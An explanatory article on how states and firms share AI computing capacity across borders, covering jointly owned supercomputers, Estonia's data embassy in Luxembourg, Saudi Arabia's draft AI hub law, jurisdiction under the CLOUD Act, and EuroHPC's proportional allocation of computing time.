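# Sharing AI computing capacity across borders: how joint and hosted data centres are arranged, filled and closed to outsiders

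## What is shared, and why states and firms share it

Sharing compute across borders means that one state, or a firm based there, uses AI computing capacity that is located in another state or that several states own together. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it now comes from AI chips, which are processors that companies such as Nvidia design for this work. Governments have long shared machines that none of them wanted to pay for alone, such as communications satellites and particle accelerators. AI data centres are more unusual to share because private companies own most of them and because a user on another continent needs only a network connection to use one.

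The host state is the state on whose territory a shared or foreign-owned facility stands. A hosting agreement, which may be a contract or a treaty, sets out the host's rights and duties.

### Inside an AI data centre

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as Seattle, cost $32 billion to build and fill with computing equipment, and take a few thousand builders about two years to complete, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI.

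The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers then expel it outdoors. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to the power that the computers draw. Fast network links connect the chips within each rack and the racks with each other, so that thousands of processors can work on one problem. Operators repair the hardware, decide which job runs when, and hold the keys and the administrator accounts.

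Most of the money in a data centre goes on computing equipment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in ten countries. Such a site is large, though too small to train the most advanced models. The American version is worth roughly $10 billion over its life and earns nearly $200 million a month at the start. Chips cost much the same everywhere, and electricity takes less than 5% of revenue in the baseline case, so cheap land and power matter less than a prospective host might hope. A year's delay costs the owner roughly $550 million, more than if the electricity price doubled. *The Compute Coalition* calls its conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is proprietary, but this comparison suggests that the best thing a host can offer is power that is available soon.

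### Training, running and using from afar

Developers use compute in two main ways. Training produces a model: the chips work through huge amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, again and again. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, single arithmetic operations. xAI trained its model Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate, on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, converting other chips into "H100 equivalents" so that they can add them up.) At a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip, the shortest possible run is

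5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days.

Real training runs fall well short of the peak rate and take longer. The chips must exchange results throughout the run, and a link between distant sites adds points of failure. Epoch AI's best guess is that developers will keep training their largest models in single data centres for about the next two years, although splitting a run would let them use spare power in several places.

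Inference, or running a finished model, is far easier to divide. Each request occupies a small group of chips for a few seconds, and the next can go to another building or country. Developers also use compute for experiments, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) splits their use into research, training and inference.

An access share is the fraction of a facility's usable capacity that a party may allocate. A party with a 10% share of a 100,000-chip facility could use 10,000 chips all year, which suits inference and research, or all 100,000 for about 36 days. Even with the chips running at peak speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would use more than a year and a half's worth of that share.

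Distance hardly hinders remote use. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to cover the 10,000 kilometres from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Training and most text generation don't need a nearby computer, though some applications, such as self-driving cars, may.

The host government, however, can cut the machines' electricity, send in inspectors or order the operator to close a customer's account. The machines are also exposed to attack by the host's enemies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates.

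Yet the host of a machine is not necessarily its user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced a dataset of large AI machines, cautions that their location does not show who uses them, since many are available remotely through the cloud. Ownership does not show this either. One entry in Epoch AI's cluster data lists the Abilene machines as leased to Oracle, then by Oracle to Microsoft, and by Microsoft to OpenAI. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) make a similar distinction for countries, between their companies and their territory. They link Swiss-headquartered companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain and Swiss territory to one, while Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. They add that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

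### Where the capacity is

The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached 17.1 million H100 equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Most of it is in two countries. In May 2025 the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI cluster performance and China had 15%, by Epoch AI's count. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 below 5%.

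In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The difference between this 72% and the older figure of three-quarters does not show a decline, because the older figure covers clusters that researchers could identify, while the newer one is based on tracking chips across borders. The American share of new capacity is rising, and reached 78% in the first half of 2026 according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch AI estimate. The same report puts China at about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of computing power is lower because it relies more on weaker chips.

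The figures for China are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat those in the cluster data as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Ownership is as concentrated as location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Most countries have nothing to share. *Globalna AI računalna središta*, an article in the Croatian computing magazine Bug, reports a University of Oxford analysis which found that only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models, and 24 have chips fit for training advanced ones.

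### Five arrangements

States and firms have found four ways of sharing such capacity, or capacity much like it. The fifth in the table is a proposal.

| Arrangement | What the parties do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly owned facility | They pay for one machine together and divide its use | LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that the EU's joint undertaking EuroHPC and a group of European states financed |
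| National facilities with pooled access | Each state keeps its own machine and gives the others time on it | PRACE, a partnership that opened national supercomputers to researchers from across Europe |
| Facility hosted for a foreign government | One state keeps servers on another's soil under special legal protection | Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg |
| Foreign company's campus with a share for the host | Foreign firms gain a site and power, and the host gains part of the capacity | The 5-gigawatt UAE–US campus planned in Abu Dhabi |
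| National chips under common monitoring | Each state gathers its chips at a few sites that the others may watch | None: a proposal that no state has tried |

Real cases fit these rows loosely. The Abu Dhabi campus is being built by G42, an Emirati firm, which is to operate it with several American companies. The label "foreign company's campus" therefore describes the users better than the builder. Estonia's data embassy, a set of servers in another country that are legally protected by agreement with the host state, stores copies of government registers and trains no AI models. It is a precedent for the legal status of a hosted facility but offers little guidance on hosting chips that draw a gigawatt of power.

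Under common monitoring, states would share knowledge of what their chips are doing. Unlike the other forms of sharing, this gives nobody extra computing time. The proposals call for states to report their sites to one another as declared data centres, which the other parties could monitor.

### Compute, models and money

Sharing compute is one of several ways to spread the gains from AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from two others. A state or company can give access to finished models through an application, a programming interface or an open release, or it can share money, such as part of company profits or tax revenue.

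Compute gives the recipient more control than access to a model does. A ministry that rents access to a foreign model through a programming interface can build services on it, but the developer decides what the model will refuse and can end the contract. With compute, the ministry can train its own model or run an openly released one without asking the developer. Money lets the ministry choose between model access and compute, but it buys few chips when few are for sale. The freedom that makes compute attractive to recipients also worries potential donors. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing can spread dangerous capabilities and intensify the competition that makes AI development less safe.

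Compute, unlike a trained model, can also run out. Economists call a benefit a club good if a group can exclude non-members from it. In the textbook case, such as a half-empty swimming pool, one more member barely affects the others. A data centre's operator can exclude users by closing their accounts, but when a machine is full, any hour one member uses is unavailable to the rest, so agreements have to fix access shares. A trained model is closer to the textbook case, because making a second copy takes nothing from the first.

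### Three motives that pull apart

For most would-be members, the main reasons to share computing capacity are cost and scarcity. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Money alone would not close the gap. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint and adds that rising prices could shut out researchers even in the United States. Electricity is also a limit. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US power generation, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's. A mid-sized country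 can power one or two giant sites but cannot match the American build-out, and a share of someone else's computing capacity may be the most it can get.

Other governments want independence from a supplier. CNAS (2025) argued for US exports on the grounds that whichever nation leads in deploying compute worldwide will gain leverage over the rules for its use. The same argument gives buyers a reason to avoid relying on that nation. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, although companies appear to own most of them. Such projects bring only partial independence. American firms supply over 95% of the world's AI chips, according to the Oxford analysis that Bug reports, so a state with its own building and power plant may still need a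 US export licence for controlled chips before it can fill the racks.

Mutual restraint appears mainly in proposals as a motive for sharing. Two rivals might each accept a limit on AI development if each could check that the other was keeping to it. Satellite images make part of this checking easy because they show the chillers of a large data centre. They do not show how the chips are used, and Epoch AI notes that outsiders often cannot tell who is using a finished site. The rivals would therefore need some view of what happens inside each other's data centres.

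These aims lead to different designs. A group that wants to save money will build a few very large sites, where it needs planning approval only once, and keep them busy with as many users as it can find. A group that wants independence will build more sites, because each government wants machines at home under its own law. An agreement for restraint needs few sites and close monitoring. Each additional user gives the monitors more work to examine and may have commercial or military reasons to hide it. Saving money and restraint therefore both favour few sites, but they require different rules on who may use them and how much others may see.

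Dennis and colleagues point to a possible bargain in which states receive access to AI's benefits on condition that they follow safety protocols. They also note that a supplier who can attach safety conditions can attach others, and that a government that joined to escape dependence would have reason to see the offer as pressure. If the benefits include new chips, monitors also have more computing capacity to watch.

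## Whose law applies inside the facility

A data centre falls under the law of the state where it stands. Under what lawyers call the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction, the authority to make and enforce rules, over what happens on its territory. The host state's courts can order a search of the building, and its police can seize the machines. Special arrangements for shared compute remove some of the host's powers by agreement.

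A second state may have a claim through the company that runs the machines. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

### The operator's government

The best-known law that applies to data stored abroad is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. It grew out of a dispute over a US warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not cover a server in Dublin, and Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider of communication or remote computing services that falls under US jurisdiction must now hand over data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the data is stored.

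Whether a company must hand over data under the Act depends on whether it controls that data. A foreign provider with enough business in the United States may have to comply, while an American firm that only rents out a building may have nothing to hand over. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order. The Act covers only data, so it does not allow the US government to seize a server in Dublin. The government can, however, use other laws, such as sanctions, to forbid American companies to serve a customer.

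Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how many data centres the nationality principle could reach. They searched 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of these projects, which made up 48% of total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value was 56%. China also has laws compelling its companies to hand over data held abroad, and those companies operated projects worth 5% of total investment value.

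These figures are rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, investment is only a stand-in for computing capacity, and public information on Chinese projects is scarce. The team could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value. Without those projects, the American share rises to three-quarters. A government that builds at home to escape foreign law may thus still be exposed to it if it chooses a foreign operator. But Richardson and colleagues caution that control depends on whether the company cooperates and what the claimant can enforce, as well as on the legal claim itself.

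### One server, three governments

Suppose a Japanese company owns a server in Portugal. An American cloud company operates it, and a Portuguese firm owns the building and buys the electricity. No treaty gives the site special protection.

| | Portugal (host) | United States (operator's home) | Japan (owner's home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order data handed over | Yes: a court can order the operator's local staff to produce it, or send police to copy it | Yes, if the operator controls the data | Only if the owner can reach the data, which an owner that leases out the machine often cannot |
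| Seize the hardware | Yes | No, unless a Portuguese court helps | No, unless a Portuguese court helps, though a Japanese court can order the owner to sell |
| Cut the power | Yes, through the grid or the building firm | No, but it can order the operator to shut the server down remotely | No, but it can order the owner to end the operator's lease |

Only Portugal can act inside the facility without a company's cooperation. International law allows a state to make rules for its companies abroad, but not to send its police there without the host country's consent. The American government therefore has to work through the operator. This can still be fast, because an engineer on another continent with an administrator account can lock out every user. The Portuguese firm that provides the building can also disconnect a tenant that stops paying.

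The governments can also give contradictory orders. If the server holds Europeans' personal data, EU law does not recognise a foreign court's demand for it unless an international agreement supports the demand, though other legal grounds for the transfer may exist. The American operator could then be penalised at home for refusing or in Europe for complying. Encryption eases the problem for stored records, because the operator can hand over nothing readable if only the customer has the keys. It is harder to protect AI work with encryption because chips ordinarily have to decrypt data before computing on it.

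### Leases, joint companies and CERN

The server in Portugal is there under an ordinary lease. Such a contract can fix the price, guarantee a level of service and send disputes to arbitrators in a neutral city, but it cannot stop the Portuguese police from entering. A joint company has the same weakness. The partners hold shares and votes, but the company is subject to the law of the state that registered it, and the site is subject to the law of the host. If the host confiscates the machines, an investment treaty may allow the foreign partner to claim compensation, though the chips may well be obsolete by the time it is awarded.

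States that want more protection can create an international organisation by treaty. The standard scientific example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose site straddles the border between France and Switzerland. Its founding states signed a convention in 1953 that took effect in 1954 and gave the laboratory legal personality, so it can own property and sign contracts. Under its agreements with France and Switzerland, officials of either country need CERN's consent to enter, and CERN is generally immune from lawsuits over its official activities unless its governing council waives the immunity.

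CERN's site crosses the French-Swiss border. French law applies on the French part and Swiss law on the Swiss part, except where CERN's own rules replace them. This caused trouble for contractors whose employees worked on both sides, so the two states and CERN agreed that the law of the country where most of the work takes place would cover the whole contract. A shared data centre could avoid this problem by being built entirely in one country.

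CERN's legal form suits a group of states that will own machines together, because it protects the facility from its members as well as its host. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking behind the LUMI supercomputer, also has its own legal personality, but under EU law. A single government that only wants a protected room in a data centre abroad needs a more limited legal arrangement.

### Estonia's room in Luxembourg

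Estonia runs much of its government on digital registers and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007. On 20 June 2017, the prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement to keep copies of the registers in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's parliament voted for it that November. A Luxembourg official told Euronews (2019) that no commercial cloud provider could have given Estonia the same guarantees about where its data was and who could reach it.

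The result, which people call a data embassy, is not legally an embassy. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it, according to the government memorandum in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill that put the agreement before Luxembourg's parliament. The two states instead wrote the convention's protections into a new treaty of ten articles.

**Premises and cost (Articles 1 and 2).** Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in full working condition and gives Estonia's authorised representative access. Estonia owns the equipment, but both countries' authorities must agree on what it installs. Estonia pays a lease cost set in a separate arrangement.

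Articles 3 and 4 of the treaty make the room inviolable. No Luxembourg official, whether a judge, soldier or police officer, may enter without Estonia's approval. The treaty presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that endangers safety. Luxembourg must also protect the room to the same standard as its own property, which under the memorandum means meeting NATO standards for physical security.

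**Equipment and data (Articles 5 and 6).** The equipment is immune from every form of legal process, so a company that wins a lawsuit against Estonia cannot have the servers seized. The data count as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or requisition. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor them. If an emergency interrupts communications, the room gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission. The agreement gives no immunity to people, including Estonian technicians.

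Under Article 7, Estonia may not use the room in a way that conflicts with international law or with the agreement's purpose, which is to host Estonian data and information systems. Renting the room out for commercial AI training would be hard to reconcile with that purpose, but Luxembourg could not go in to check how the room was being used.

Under Article 8, international and EU law govern the agreement, with Luxembourg's law filling gaps where applicable. Disputes under the article go to a panel of three arbitrators. Each side appoints one, and those two choose a third who is a national of neither state. If the panel is incomplete three months after the notice of the request, either side may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments. The panel's decision is final.

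**Changes and duration (Articles 9 and 10).** Both states must consent to an amendment. The agreement has no end date, and either state can leave with 24 months' notice without giving a reason. Luxembourg must then return the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative. If nobody can identify one, as might happen if an invader removed the Estonian government, Luxembourg must protect the data and equipment as it would its own archives until a legal representative appears.

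The 2017 agreement on Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg prevents Luxembourg from enforcing its own law in the room by search, seizure or lawsuit. It contains no general clause that puts the room under Estonian law, although data embassies are often described as places abroad where the guest's own law applies. Estonia can still regulate its own officials and archives, as it can anywhere, and while only Estonians use the room, this may have the same practical effect as applying Estonian law there. If a facility had several users or a private operator, the parties would have to agree on which law governs disputes between them.

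### The Saudi draft and other special zones

A host can also pass legislation to create a special legal zone and open it to foreigners. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, for instance, applies English common law to business disputes, while the country's criminal law still applies there. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) cites a Bahraini law that lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own rules to data in designated cloud environments, subject to case-by-case approval.

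Saudi Arabia has proposed the most elaborate version. Its telecommunications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments for a month. The word "AI" appears only in the draft's title, according to the law firm CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025). The draft sets out three classes of "hub", each of which is a whole data centre or a clearly separated part of one.

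| | Estonia in Luxembourg | Private hub (draft) | Extended hub (draft) | Virtual hub (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Estonia, in a leased space | The guest government | An operator that the guest government vouches for | A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Law for the contents | Protected as Estonian archives | The guest's | The guest's | That of the customer's home state |
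| Immunities | Room, equipment and data | Staff, premises, communications, data and technology, within limits set by treaty | Unclear | None listed |
| How the host can end it | 24 months' notice | Order of the Council of Ministers, then a transition period set by treaty | Same as private hub | Order of the Council of Ministers, then at least 120 days |

The virtual hub differs most from the Luxembourg model because it needs no treaty with the customer's government. A German company could store data with an approved Saudi provider, and German courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over that content. CMS adds that Saudi authorities would help enforce the German courts' orders.

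This jurisdiction would not be fully exclusive. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, Saudi authorities could act if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content might harm the kingdom or interfere in another state's affairs. The Council of Ministers could end the arrangement for any class of hub to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ceased. Local authorities could also enter a private hub in an emergency, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

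Luxembourg needs no reason to leave its agreement, so on paper its right to withdraw is broader, but the time a guest has to move out matters more. A guest with two years' notice might have a replacement ready, since OpenAI's Abilene site takes roughly that long to build. In 120 days a customer could copy its files elsewhere but could hardly build a new data centre for a large cluster of AI chips. A guest government negotiating a private hub would therefore do well to focus on the transition period, which the draft leaves open.

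The law does not appear to be in force. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported in January that it had not yet been enacted, and the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May.

### From stored records to AI computing

The Forum's paper, written with the consultancy Bain & Company, proposes a common framework for "digital embassies", a term that covers computing as well as storage. The framework is a non-binding checklist for governments that want to negotiate. It groups their decisions under five headings: political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules.

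Much of the legal advice restates what Estonia and Luxembourg already settled, such as immunities and how to resolve disputes. The newer advice is about running the systems. Host and guest should log every request for access to data, and a joint commission could review the logs. The guest's work should be kept separate from other customers' work, and sensitive tasks should use confidential computing, in which the processor gives some protection to data that ordinary encryption leaves exposed while it is in use. Guests should be able to move their data and software to another provider, and the parties should rehearse such a move in advance.

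The World Economic Forum recommends considering time-limited protections so that a surge in the host country's demand does not displace the guest. Such protections matter much more for AI than for stored records, because a host short of computing capacity could honour every immunity and still give the guest's jobs a low priority. The framework sets no minimum amount of computing time or power, so the parties would have to write these minimums into their agreement.

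G42 (2026), the Emirati firm behind the planned Abu Dhabi campus, launched a "Digital Embassies" product in January for governments that want to run AI abroad under their own law. Agreements between governments would provide the legal protection, and G42's software would control access and security. G42's announcement compares sovereignty to a flag that travels with a piece of computing work, but the host government would have to recognise that sovereignty. Dayanand, in *G42 unveils Digital Embassies to let nations deploy AI with full control*, reported continuing talks with partner governments but no signed agreement.

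A later G42 deal does cover AI hardware. Ghosh (2026), in *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*, reports that the firm agreed to deploy a supercomputer in India with technology from the American chipmaker Cerebras. Because the machine would be in India, Indian law would apply unless the parties agreed otherwise. The report does not establish that the deal creates a data embassy.

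The treaties cited as precedents are older, and there are few of them. Monaco set up a data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021, as Estonia had done earlier. *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk* (Davison, 2026) reports a prediction by the research firm Gartner that at least 15% of nations in volatile regions will have formal data embassy agreements by 2029. That forecast starts from only a few nations and concerns continuity of government services, so it is weak evidence that states will extend such protection to large AI clusters.

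### What immunity cannot supply

Immunity from the host's police does not guarantee a data centre electricity or water. Luxembourg promised Estonia a room in full working condition, but the emergency priority in their treaty covers communications and does not mention electricity. That gap is tolerable for a few racks of servers with a generator nearby, but it would be serious for a site that draws as much power as a city. CERN, which also has immunities, ended its 2022 accelerator season two weeks early to save power during Europe's energy crisis. The Forum puts the water use of the largest AI sites at up to 19 million litres a day, about as much as a town of 50,000 people needs, so a host in a drought may have to choose between supplying a site and supplying a town.

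The host also cannot promise replacement chips, since these may still need a US export licence. Even with an inviolable building in a friendly country, a guest could lose capacity as parts failed, so it would need separate commitments from the suppliers and their governments.

Even the promises a host can make depend on its willingness to keep them. If Luxembourg's police entered the Estonian room, Estonia could go to arbitration, but the tribunal might take more than three months to assemble and would have no police of its own. The hypothetical 100-megawatt American site that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled would lose nearly $600 million in revenue, at the initial rate, if it went three months without service. Luxembourg has strong reasons to keep its promises, since it shares the EU and NATO with Estonia and wants to market itself as a trustworthy place for data. A guest without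 such ties to its host would depend more on being able to leave.

Estonia also keeps its original registers at home, so a breach in Luxembourg could expose secrets but would not by itself stop the government from working. A state whose only large AI machine was abroad would have nothing to switch to during arbitration.

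## How capacity is divided among those who pay for it

Immunity can keep the host's police out of a shared machine, but it does not settle how many hours each partner gets. Partners who pay for one facility together usually divide its time as they divided the bill:

share_i = contribution_i / total cost

Under a proportional rule, each party's share of computing time equals its share of the funding. If three states put €50 million, €30 million and €20 million into a €100 million machine, they get 50%, 30% and 20% of its time, and nobody has to judge whose research is worth more. Some organisations have instead based payment on use. Intelsat, which operated communications satellites for many states, set each member's investment by how much it used the system.

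### What the partners must settle first

Partners that divide capacity by percentage need to agree what the percentage measures. Supercomputing centres often count node-hours, each of which is an hour's use of one server (a node). But a node may hold four AI chips or none, so a partner that received its share in nodes without AI chips could do very little AI work. Chip-hours suit AI better, although they need a conversion rate once a site has two generations of chips. The partners also need to agree whether to count time lost to maintenance. A site with 10,000 chips would have 87.6 million chip-hours a year if it ran without interruption, but only about 79 million if repairs took up a tenth of the time.

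A partner's share can change even more depending on which costs are included in the total. Suppose a machine costs €300 million to buy and €200 million to run over its life, and one partner pays €105 million towards the purchase and nothing afterwards. That partner has paid 35% of the purchase price but only 21% of the full cost. The same formula gives both figures, so the partners have to choose which total to use. They also need a way to value contributions other than money. A host often provides the building, the grid connection and the staff, and it benefits from valuing them generously.

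Members cannot store unused computing time. If one member leaves its 20% share idle in January and claims 40% in February, the others lose hours they paid for. The simplest remedy is to let unused time lapse after a fixed period. Other members can run jobs on the idle chips, provided those jobs stop when the owner returns, and everyone gains if their busy periods differ.

Scheduling software commonly ranks waiting jobs partly by how much of its share each member has recently used, which brings usage close to the agreed percentages over a year. But it will not clear the machine for a member with a 10% share that needs every chip for five weeks for a large training run. To make room for such runs, the members must agree in advance when they will stop their own work.

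Finally, a member may want to sell time it does not need. Submarine cable owners and Europe's supercomputing body have taken very different positions on who may buy it.

### EuroHPC's version of the rule

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) requires the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and other states buy supercomputers together, to apply the formula. The EU's governments added AI machines in *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) and much larger AI sites in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026).

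In each case the EU gets time in proportion to its payment, but the cost in the denominator varies.

| Type of machine | Most the EU may pay | Cost used to work out its share | Most time it can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end, quantum or AI-optimised | 50% of purchase and running costs | Purchase and running | 50% |
| Mid-range | 35% of purchase and running costs | Purchase and running | 35% |
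| Industrial-grade, bought with companies | 35% of purchase cost | Purchase only | 35% |
| AI gigafactory | 17% of investment in computing equipment, or time worth as much | That investment, or the amount of time bought | 17% if it pays for equipment |

The EU would benefit most from the machine in the earlier example, with its shares of 35% and 21%, if it were industrial-grade. The EU could pay €105 million and take 35% of the time, while the companies paid 79% of the lifetime cost for the other 65%. The 2021 regulation is inconsistent about which cost determines the EU's share of time on high-end machines. The preamble bases it on what the EU paid towards acquiring them, but the binding text of Article 17 bases it on the total cost of ownership, which includes running costs.

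The rest of the time goes to the host state, or to the group of states that finance the machine with the host. The preamble describes shares based on contributions, but Article 17 leaves the states to agree on the split. The group can later admit another state with the European Commission's consent. The EU keeps its percentage, so the new state's time comes out of the states' part.

The machine's operator must have its costs and its users' hours audited, and must report on the use of time by 31 January each year. An upgrade doesn't change the EU's percentage of the original capacity, and the EU gets a share of the added capacity proportional to what it paid for the upgrade. After at least five years, EuroHPC can transfer a high-end machine to the host institution, which must pay for the machine's remaining value.

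### JUPITER and LUMI

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is EuroHPC's most powerful machine. The EU and Germany jointly invested €500 million in it, according to InfoCom's *Η Ευρώπη εισέρχεται στην εποχή της εξακλίμακας με τον υπερυπολογιστή JUPITER* (2025). The EU contributed half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest.

The machine has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. Ignoring downtime, the division works out as follows:

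- whole machine: 24,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ 210 million chip-hours a year
- EU's share: €250 million / €500 million = 50%, or 105 million chip-hours
- most that the EU may sell commercially: 20% of its share, or 21 million chip-hours

The last figure is a tenth of the machine, equal to 2,400 chips running all year. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 240 days on all of JUPITER at peak speed, or 16 months on the EU's half.

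JUPITER ranks fifth in the world in the TOP500 list of November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). That ranking overstates its standing as an AI machine, because the list ranks machines on high-precision arithmetic, which AI training mostly does not need, and because AI companies rarely enter their own clusters.

Funders also get votes. The EU holds half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board. When the board decides how to buy or operate a particular machine, the states that contributed to it share the other half in proportion to what they paid. A decision needs 75% of the votes, so neither the EU nor Germany can decide alone on a machine that only they financed.

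LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, is an example of group ownership. EuroHPC bought it under an earlier regulation, and the EU again holds half of the computing time. Finland and about ten other European states divide the other half according to their contributions, so a state that provided a tenth of the group's money gets about 5% of the total time. A small country can thus have a guaranteed share of a large computer without having to find a site or run the machine, but it doesn't get the jobs and expertise that come with hosting.

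### Who gets the EU's half

A state can plan around its own percentage, while the EU's time goes to individual users who apply for it, normally through an open call in which experts review the proposals. Access is free for public-sector users, for companies working on EU-funded research and, where EuroHPC considers it appropriate, for smaller companies working on their own innovations. Most users with free access must publish what they learn, but the smaller companies are exempt. Other commercial users pay a market price and can have at most 20% of the EU's time on each machine. Their payments go towards EuroHPC's running costs.

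Some users can skip the normal review. The board can write separate rules for projects it considers strategic. EuroHPC's director must grant direct access if the EU asks for it in an emergency or for purposes the EU considers essential to its security and defence. In 2024 the Council told the board to set special conditions for AI machines, with dedicated access for start-ups and smaller companies. Only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI are eligible.

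The articles on access time do not provide for a state to sell its hours. Since 2026 a state has been able to donate time to EuroHPC, which adds it to the EU's share and gives it mainly to start-ups and smaller companies. EuroHPC does not count the donated time towards what the state owes. A state with idle chips therefore has no financial reason to donate time on them, though it may do so out of goodwill.

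### Who may join, and who may supply

The 2021 statutes list the EU, its 27 member states, Iceland and Norway as members. They also admit Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey if they are associated with one of the EU programmes that fund EuroHPC. An associated country takes part in the programme from outside the EU, usually in return for a payment. Two industry associations can join as private members.

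Any other country associated with the research programme Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme may apply to join EuroHPC. It must accept the statutes, contribute money and explain how its national strategy fits EuroHPC's aims. The governing board then decides. A member can leave with six months' notice but must still meet obligations that EuroHPC took on before the member gave notice.

For machines that EuroHPC acquired after 2020, the EU's share of computing time is open to users in any EU state or any country associated with either programme, even if that country is not a EuroHPC member. The board can also admit users from elsewhere if it decides this serves the EU's interests.

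The board has a similar power over equipment. For security reasons, it can set conditions for suppliers' participation or limit which of them may compete to supply a machine. It can also restrict suppliers where a purchase directly affects the EU's "strategic autonomy", its ability to act without depending on others. All EuroHPC supercomputers must be located in an EU member state. The original rules also required their use to focus on civilian applications, but the Council of the European Union removed that wording in January 2026.

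### What Canada gained in October 2026

Canada became a participating state on 30 October 2026, during an EU–Canada summit in Montreal, according to OKDIARIO's *Es oficial*. It was the 39th state to join. Earlier participants included Britain, Israel and Turkey, according to UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*, which cited Politico.

Researchers and businesses in Canada can now apply for time on JUPITER, the government told the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. They can also use the network's quantum computers and its 19 "AI factories", centres that combine a supercomputer with support for AI developers. The reported terms do not give Canada a set percentage of capacity or number of chip-hours, so its actual use will depend on how well its applicants compete with Europeans.

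Canada helps fund Europe's supercomputers indirectly, without owning a share of any machine. It joined Horizon Europe as an associated country in 2024 and is paying €99.3 million over four years, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. Horizon Europe finances part of EuroHPC, so some of that money supports the computers.

Canada's 2024 association also makes it harder to tell how much of its access was new. As worded, the 2021 regulation already let users in associated countries apply for the EU's time on machines acquired after 2020, including JUPITER. If EuroHPC applied the rule this way, joining EuroHPC mainly gave Canada a seat on the board and a firmer place in joint projects. The EU's time on older machines such as LUMI, however, is for users in the EU or in countries associated with Horizon 2020, the previous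 research programme. Canada was not one of those countries, so Canadians may need a board decision to use the older machines.

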